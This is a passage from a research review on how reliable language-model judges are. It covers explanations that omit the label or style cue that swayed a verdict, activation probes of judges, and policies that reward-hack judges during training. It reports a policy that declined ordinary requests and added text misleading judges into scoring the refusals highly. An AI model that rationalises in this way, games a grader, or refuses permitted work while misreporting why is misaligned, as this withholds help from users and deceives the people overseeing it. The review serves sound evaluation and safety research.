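Qwen3's 13% for education is the highest acknowledgement rate in the table, but it is still low compared with the label's effect. By the reasoning in the invented example, the label overturned at least 74 of Qwen3's 200 verdicts and only 26 justifications mentioned it, so at least 48 overturned verdicts had justifications that left it out. None of Claude 3 Haiku's justifications mentioned its 71-point preference for the newer date.

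The gender labels shifted verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction across judges and datasets, which gives a rough idea of how much verdicts can move by chance. Shifts of about that size for other labels, including several in *The Silent Judge*, are therefore weak evidence individually.

On the factual answers in ELI5, Gemma named the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 in 57%. On the stories those rates fell to 0% and 5%, although the dates moved the verdicts almost as much (31 and 29 points, compared with 37 and 32 on ELI5). How often a judge named the date was therefore a poor guide to how much the date had swayed its verdicts. Perhaps a date seems a more respectable reason for preferring a scientific explanation than for preferring a story.

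Mentioning a cue in a justification doesn't prove that the cue influenced the verdict, either. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 justifications, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points.

Marioriyad and colleagues report that open models sometimes name the cue and closed models almost never do, but this difference depends on Gemma and Qwen3. Llama, which is also open, never named a cue in more than 7.5% of its justifications.

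The study provides little evidence about size. The three open models have 27, 70 and 235 billion parameters, and their shifts don't fall steadily as size increases. Qwen3, the largest, shifted more for education than any other judge. The models also come from three different companies, so size isn't their only difference. The study also doesn't compare judges with and without reasoning, since the prompt again asked for the verdict before the reason.

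All of these cues are labels around the text. Neither study changed the length, tone or formatting of an answer.

### Padding and confident wording

What counts as acknowledging a style cue is less obvious. If a judge calls a padded summary "more detailed", its justification reflects the padding but presents it as a merit. Counting justifications that mention length would miss this case, and counting mentions of detail as well would bring in many judgements where the summary really was more detailed.

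In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to estimate how often the wording of a judge's explanation fitted the cue. They tested five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. In most of their experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

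The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. They compared three ways of judging. In the direct method, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the structured method, it assesses accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on the same four criteria and supports each with a quotation. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict only on them.

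The table shows the range across the five judges. The shift is how far the share of verdicts for the altered summary rose, in percentage points.

| Cue and measure | Direct | Structured reasoning | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: shift in verdicts | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Padding: explanations that fit the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Confident tone: shift in verdicts | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
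| Confident tone: explanations that fit the cue | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Padding and confidence swayed verdicts more with structured reasoning than with the direct method, and the explanations fitted the cue more often. The explanations also changed more when the verdict stayed the same. When the cue was padding, their average distance from the original explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22–0.28 with structured reasoning and 0.14–0.18 with the direct method. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give a judge more opportunities to reward an assertive tone. Huang and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why reasoning judges rewarded long, specific answers.

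However, it's doubtful that the judges reasoned before reaching a verdict. The paper describes structured reasoning as writing notes and scores before the verdict, but the prompt it prints calls for only a verdict and then an explanation, the same output format as the direct method. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the comparison shows the effect of listing four criteria, not of reasoning before the verdict.

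Fixing the evidence first looks much better at resisting cues, but ties complicate the comparison. Before the researchers added any cue, judges using this method called 82–94% of pairs ties, compared with 71–84% for judges using structured reasoning. Judges using the direct method called no ties, although the prompt allowed them. Ties were the right answer here, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also get a perfect score for resisting cues.

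Ties can't explain the whole advantage of fixing evidence first over structured reasoning. Mistral-7B rated 82% of pairs as ties when it fixed its evidence first, and Gemma-2-9B rated 84% as ties with structured reasoning. Yet padding moved Mistral's verdicts by at most 2 points and Gemma's by at least 9. Requiring quotes as evidence probably helped, because a redundant sentence offers little new to quote. The study has no confidence intervals, though, and covers only small models and one kind of task.

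The same paper also tested labels, but those results are hard to trust. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose candidate 1 in 54% of pairs under the direct method. When labels said that a language model had written candidate 1 and an older summarising program had written candidate 2, it chose candidate 1 every time. With the labels reversed, it still chose candidate 1 in 80% of pairs, more than without labels, though following the labels should have moved its choices towards candidate 2. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose candidate 1 every time under both labellings. Something other than the meaning of the labels must have driven much of the shift towards candidate 1.

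Writing style can also influence decisions outside grading without appearing in the reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks, using an automated search for features that changed a model's decision but were missing from its chain of thought. The search found the formality of the writing, as well as gender and race in hiring, which earlier work had found by hand.

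### Three ways a cue can go unmentioned

Suppose a judge prefers a story labelled 2025 and praises its pacing. If the label determined the verdict before the judge considered the pacing, and the judge added the praise to support that verdict, the explanation is a rationalization in the strict sense.

Or the label may have changed how the judge read the story, so that it assessed the pacing more favourably. The praise would then accurately describe what led to the verdict, but the label would have distorted the judge's assessment of the pacing.

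Another possibility is that the verdict depended on both the pacing and the date, but the explanation mentioned only the pacing. In that case the explanation is true but incomplete.

All three can produce a large verdict shift and an acknowledgement rate of zero, so the cue-swap studies can't distinguish them, but the best remedy depends on which is happening. If judges settle on a verdict too early, making them collect evidence first could help. If the label distorts how they read the evidence, it will also distort the evidence they collect, and removing the label is safest. If they only leave the label out of their explanations, asking them directly what influenced them might get them to mention it, though the verdict would be no less biased.

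### Editing, removing and transplanting the reasoning

If a judge reasons before its verdict, researchers could test these possibilities by changing the reasoning. They could delete it and see whether the verdict stays the same, cut it off at different points to find when the verdict becomes fixed, or insert a mistake and see whether the verdict follows it. No published study appears to have done this to a judge's own reasoning in a cue-swap test. The closest evidence on judges comes from Villuri and colleagues, who didn't edit the reasoning but found that judges rarely reason their way from one verdict to the other.

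In a question-answering experiment, Zaman and Srivastava (2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*) gave models hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In three small models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. By the usual standard, all of this reasoning is unfaithful.

They then separated the hint from the reasoning it produced. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer.

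Direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a judge has a 40% chance of choosing story A when it sees no labels and uses its original reasoning. If the researchers add the label "2025" to story A but keep the original reasoning, the chance rises to 45%, a direct effect of 5 points. If they remove the label but insert the reasoning the judge wrote when it saw the label, the chance rises to 60%, an indirect effect of 20 points. In this example, most of the label's influence passes through the reasoning, even if no date appears in it.

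Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects in reasoning that did not mention the professor hint, for all three small models on all three datasets. When the prompt revealed the answer in hidden-looking metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. They conclude that leaving out a hint does not prove that reasoning is unfaithful, because the reasoning may still have helped produce the answer.

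That is a fair objection to relying on mentions alone, but an indirect effect doesn't rule out rationalization. A model could settle on the hinted answer immediately, write a one-sided case for it, and then give the same answer when it reads that case without the hint. To check for this, researchers would also need to know which answer the model would have given before it began to reason.

They also tested whether the same model mentions the hint in some responses but not in others. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the two Llama models. With the other hints, taking more samples made little difference. The professor-hint results suggest that some omissions happen by chance, but someone who reads a single explanation from a judge could still see no mention of the hint.

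Their results for a model trained to reason are mixed. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode still usually failed to mention hints, although the omission rate fell to about 65% in the best case. With the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, meaning the reasoning pushed the model away from the hinted answer. Reasoning may therefore partly offset a cue that it doesn't mention.

Counting mentions of the hint is unreliable. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect them found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their main findings held when they limited the analysis to reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

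### What truncation can get wrong

Cutting a model's reasoning short to test when it reached its verdict also removes information. If a judge has worked out that an answer contains an error and researchers delete that step, its verdict may change even though the rest of its reasoning was sound. In *CRoS* (2026), models trained with two rewards based on such truncation tests learned to write less informative reasoning. Only 27% and 30% of their responses explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for models trained with the paper's own method, which scrambles the reasoning instead.

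Accidental truncation can mislead researchers as well. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an open model on questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the car has to come too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to make the model commit to the wrong answer less often (45–95%, depending on the condition), but many responses had run out of tokens before giving an answer. With 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85–100% and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared. In one typical response, the model carefully compared walking speed, weather and effort but never worked out how the car would get there.

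*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried examining the probabilities a judge assigns to each verdict and found that this doesn't work for a judge that reasons first. By the time the judge reaches the verdict field, its reasoning has already stated a conclusion, and the verdict only copies it. The probabilities therefore don't show when or why the judge reached that conclusion.

### Evidence from inside the judge

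Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for a cue's influence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. This way, they don't have to rely on the judge's own explanation of its verdict.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 judges on the part of LLMBar where the more polished answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. That figure overstates how much information about answer quality the activations contain, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. But when the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when it was trained on shuffled labels.

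These judges therefore had some information about which answer was better, even when their verdicts favored the more polished one. This fits better with a cue outweighing the evidence than with a cue completely distorting how the judge interpreted the evidence. It doesn't prove that, because the classifier learned from human labels how to use the information, and the judge may never have used it that way. Mukherjee and Sitaram make the same distinction. They show that the information is present and that changing the activations can change the verdict, but not that the judge relied on the information to reach its own verdict.

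In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of three judges that correspond to particular cues, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked an answer. Adding a direction to an ordinary answer's activations lowered its score much as the cue itself did. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back to nearly normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A simple classifier based on these directions also predicted which scores a cue would lower. Given one affected score and one unaffected score from datasets it had not seen, it picked out the affected one about 82% of the time across three datasets, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

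The same study also compared seven judges of different sizes. Unfavourable cues lowered scores on a ten-point scale by 0.85 to 0.94 points for the three judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues say the shifts do not track model size, but the three small judges had the three largest shifts. Most of the cues were labels, and the judges come from several companies, so this is only modest evidence that stronger judges resist cues better.

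Neither study compared the activations with written explanations. A follow-up study could check whether a judge's explanation mentions the cue more often when its activations show the cue's strong influence. If it doesn't, the activations would be the better warning sign, at least for open models.

### Correct verdicts with unfaithful explanations

Someone who only wants to rank models might reasonably reply that explanations don't matter as long as the verdicts are right. *C2-Faith* (2026) points out that a chain of reasoning can reach the right answer through invalid steps, or justify an answer the model reached by other means. In the invented example, the judge chose the same story under both labellings in 70 pairs, and those verdicts could all be correct even if the explanations gave the wrong reasons.

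The reply doesn't cover the other 30 pairs. If one story in a pair is better, a judge that changes its choice when the labels are swapped must be wrong in one of the two runs. An explanation that doesn't mention the label makes that mistake harder to find. This matters most to people who read explanations to decide which verdicts to trust, such as a safety reviewer who checks only the doubtful cases.

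A faithful explanation doesn't make a verdict correct. On ELI5, Qwen3's and Gemma's explanations often listed the date as an influence, but the date still shifted the models' verdicts by more than 30 points. Someone choosing a judge should therefore measure directly how much a cue shifts its verdicts. The judge's explanations can reveal a bias, but explanations that don't mention one aren't evidence that the judge is unbiased.

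## Training a model against a judge

Researchers who add style cues to answers and count the changed verdicts can test only the cues they think of. When a developer trains a policy on a judge's scores, the policy tries many answers and becomes more likely to write whatever the judge scores highly, including things that nobody thought to test.

Training repeats a short loop. The policy writes several answers to one request, for example eight, and the judge scores them. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The policy changes with each round while the judge usually stays fixed. A common algorithm called GRPO decides how strongly to promote each answer by comparing its score with the rest of the group:

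Advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a judge gives 7.0 to four answers and 7.1 to four others that are equally good but end with a compliment. The average is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the answers with the compliment get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the compliment added five points instead of a tenth of a point.

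A consistent preference can therefore steer training even if it is too slight to change most verdicts on a fixed test. (It matters less when the answers also differ in quality, because those differences make up more of the spread.) So the tie test may be a better warning of this effect than the win-rate shift. For example, Llama 3 70B clearly favoured apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tie test, although they changed its win rates only slightly.

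### How a rare weakness becomes common

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the policy's original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty and answers with and without some feature differ only in a fixed bonus from the judge, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has

New odds of the feature = original odds × e^(bonus / β)

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a flourish that the judge overrates by half a point. With the penalty β at 0.1, training can multiply the odds of the flourish by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its share of answers from 1% to 60%. A fixed test of 500 ordinary answers would contain only about five with the flourish. Doubling the penalty holds the share to 11% but also limits how much the policy can improve in other ways.

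*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with length. The researchers trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the model also learned to write critiques of its own solutions, and a critique received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. In early trials, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards verbose text.

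Norman and colleagues had found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger relative of this judge. The tasks differ, and a longer critique can make more arguments, but a test on ordinary answers would probably have given little warning that long critiques could overwhelm this judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this and made them useful. Without critiques, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. The shorter critiques raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for longer. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%.

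### The role of a reference judge

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality that the training doesn't use. For math problems, researchers can check answers against a key. For essays and advice, they would ideally ask people, but the model being trained produces new answers throughout training, and people can't grade them all.

Many studies therefore follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and use a stronger model in place of people. This reference judge labels the data used to train a smaller judge, the smaller judge trains the policy, and the reference judge grades the result. If the smaller judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting a mistake that only the smaller judge makes. Exploiting a mistake that both judges make raises both scores, so the policy appears to have improved.

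### Reasoning judges as trainers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare judges with and without reasoning. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

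The judges without reasoning learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then received rewards for matching its scores. Each judge was used to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps.

Nearly every policy eventually earned close to the top score from the judge that trained it. Policies trained by judges without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Policies trained by reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from the reference judge.

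The table shows these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement on ordinary answers | Policies after training, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
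| 4B, reasoning, trained with rewards only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 89.3 | High scores |

A developer who chose a judge by agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, which led to reward hacking, over the 4B reasoning judge that had imitated the reference judge. The two 4B judges were less than a point apart in agreement, but the policies trained against them turned out very differently. Agreement on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual answers a policy discovers.

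More reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that had learned to reason for an average of 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than one that used 200, and neither did as well on average as the one that used 982. But the judges that reasoned less also agreed less with the reference judge to begin with. A 1.7B reasoning judge led to less severe hacking than a 1.7B judge without reasoning, but didn't prevent it.

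### High scores for unhelpful answers

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge about whether declining was right. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores even though its instructions included a warning about answers written to win a high score. Further changes to the instructions didn't solve the problem.

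The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge Liu and colleagues used for a newer version of Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the harder prompts it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained by an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, also misled GPT-4.1, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

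Those scores include Arena-Hard's style control. Without it, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so style control removed only a small part of its advantage. For the other policy, style control raised the creative-writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%. Style control adjusts for length and formatting, but not for misleading claims in an answer about the answer itself.

The experiment supports using reasoning judges if the aim is to train policies that the reference judge scores highly. But that aim assumes that the reference judge can identify good answers, which it failed to do here. The reasoning judges had apparently copied it so closely that they gave undeserved high scores to the same outputs. Policies trained against them exploited mistakes that the reference judge shared, whereas policies trained against judges without reasoning exploited mistakes that it could detect. In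 terms of the earlier illustration, imitation may have removed much of the smaller judge's noise while preserving the reference judge's biases.

Apart from the researchers' own reading, every grade in the experiment came from a language model, so people might have found both kinds of policy useless by the end of training.

The results also show that long reasoning didn't protect the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, from being misled. In one judgment that Liu and colleagues reproduce, it accepted a false claim in the output as fact, then reasoned from it to a high score.

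### Checking an answer independently

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers, so it didn't have to depend on a reference judge. Qwen3 models wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and were trained on their own verdicts. For the 4B model, the judge approved 72% of answers before training and 94% after, but only about 20% were correct both times.

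The accuracy was low because Zhou had the models answer without working through the problems. Low accuracy leaves a lot of room for hacking, since a judge's approval rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the 4B model worked step by step and got 84% right, the gap between approval rate and accuracy was only about 9 points.

Larger judges that had no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. The rate rose from 57% to 77% for a 14B judge and from 65% to 91% for the 4B judge. Greater size helped, but the 14B judge still ended up accepting a larger share of wrong answers than the 4B judge had at the start. Wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the result.

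How the judge reasoned made a much larger difference. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer being judged. When this method provided the reward during training, the rate stayed at zero.

This remedy depends on having a final answer to compare. Two good replies to an open-ended request can differ completely, so a mismatch with the judge's own reply doesn't prove an error, and the judge has to rely on its impression of quality. Arena-Hard's prompt for its harder questions also has the judge write its own answer first, yet the policy trained on pairs still scored 86.2%.

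### The judge's own ability or its gap to the policy

Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge further made the policy hack it sooner. This could be because a weaker judge makes more mistakes, or because it is further behind the policy in ability. Better judges should become harder to hack if the cause is the judge's own ability, but if the cause is the gap, judges must keep improving as fast as the policies they train.

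Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges of several sizes. There were 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges answered yes or no to whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, without reasoning first. Wang measured how far training had increased the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted:

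Fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is the current share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and F₀ is the share before training. A fraction of 0 means nothing has changed, and 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

Wang chose two comparisons before running the experiments that completed them. In each, the less capable judge had the larger lead over its policy.

| Policy and Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's size relative to the policy | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
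|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

The size gap between judge and policy does not seem to determine how quickly the judge is fooled. If it did, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5 against the 0.5B policy as the 7B judge did against the 1.5B policy, but it got there about three and a half times sooner. The other comparison supports the same conclusion.

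Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended with lower fooled fractions (a rank correlation of −0.69). The gap correlated more weakly with the fooled fraction, at −0.30, and the confidence interval included zero. But Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to show formally that the judge's ability matters more than the gap.

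Larger judges did better within each model family. Against the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 for Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It fell from 0.83 to 0.67 for Llama judges with 3 and 8 billion, and from 0.99 to 0.85 for OLMo judges with 1 and 7 billion. Size predicted performance poorly across families. The 7B OLMo judge was slightly worse than the 3B Qwen judge.

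The answers that misled these judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. A judge that redid the sum would probably have noticed the error, so the results may not hold for reasoning judges. The wrong answers that judges accepted also showed no sign of padding, as they were generally no longer than those the judges rejected.

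Only one judge was smaller than the policy it trained (0.6 billion parameters versus 1.5 billion). It solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they train.

### Judge size in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that training against larger judges produced better policies, but its result on reasoning was different. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then used them to train story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories.

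On the Elo scale used to rate the policies, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. Doubling the size of a judge without reasoning was associated with a gain of about 136 points for its policy, and doubling the size of a reasoning judge with a gain of about 116. The benefit continued when the judge was larger than the policy. With judges that didn't reason, a 4B policy trained by a 14B judge (1,630 points) did almost as well as an 8B policy trained by a 4B judge (1,645). Among the reasoning judges, the 8B model slightly outperformed the 14B one.

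At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test more often than judges without reasoning did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge gave a higher rating to the policy trained by the judge without reasoning. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. More training on the fixed task could also make a judge less effective at training a policy. One reasoning judge produced a stronger policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after further training, when it was 82.3% accurate.

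This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the reasoning judges in the two studies were trained differently. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs with rewards alone, the method that also led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' study. The reference judge in Raychev and colleagues' study gave its verdict without reasoning, so the judges without reasoning resembled it more closely. In both studies, the judges that did best had learned to judge the same way as the reference judge, which may have mattered more than whether they reasoned.

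A check with another judge, Qwen3-235B, did not confirm the advantage. It preferred stories from the policies trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. There were also signs of a stylistic shortcut. In one of the highest-rated versions of a 4B policy, trained by a 4B judge without reasoning, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't tell that nearly all of them begin this way.

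### Small policies and short training runs

Apart from the Gemini model, the policies in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Wang ran each combination of policy and judge only two to four times, and Raychev and colleagues report one run per combination. None of the studies measured how much the judges' verdicts changed when only a style cue changed, so they test resistance to hacking in general more than resistance to style.

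It is unclear whether larger policies would exploit judges more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between the training score and the reference score. They warn that one of their results contradicts other internal findings, and Wang interprets this as a reference to the policy-size result. Wang also cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found that more capable agents could exploit flawed rewards more, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour.

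In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge's scores for policies trained by reasoning judges also changed suddenly. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, probably because the policies had learned to mislead that judge. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and Raychev and colleagues' main runs about 460, so a judge that seemed reliable in either study might have failed with longer training.
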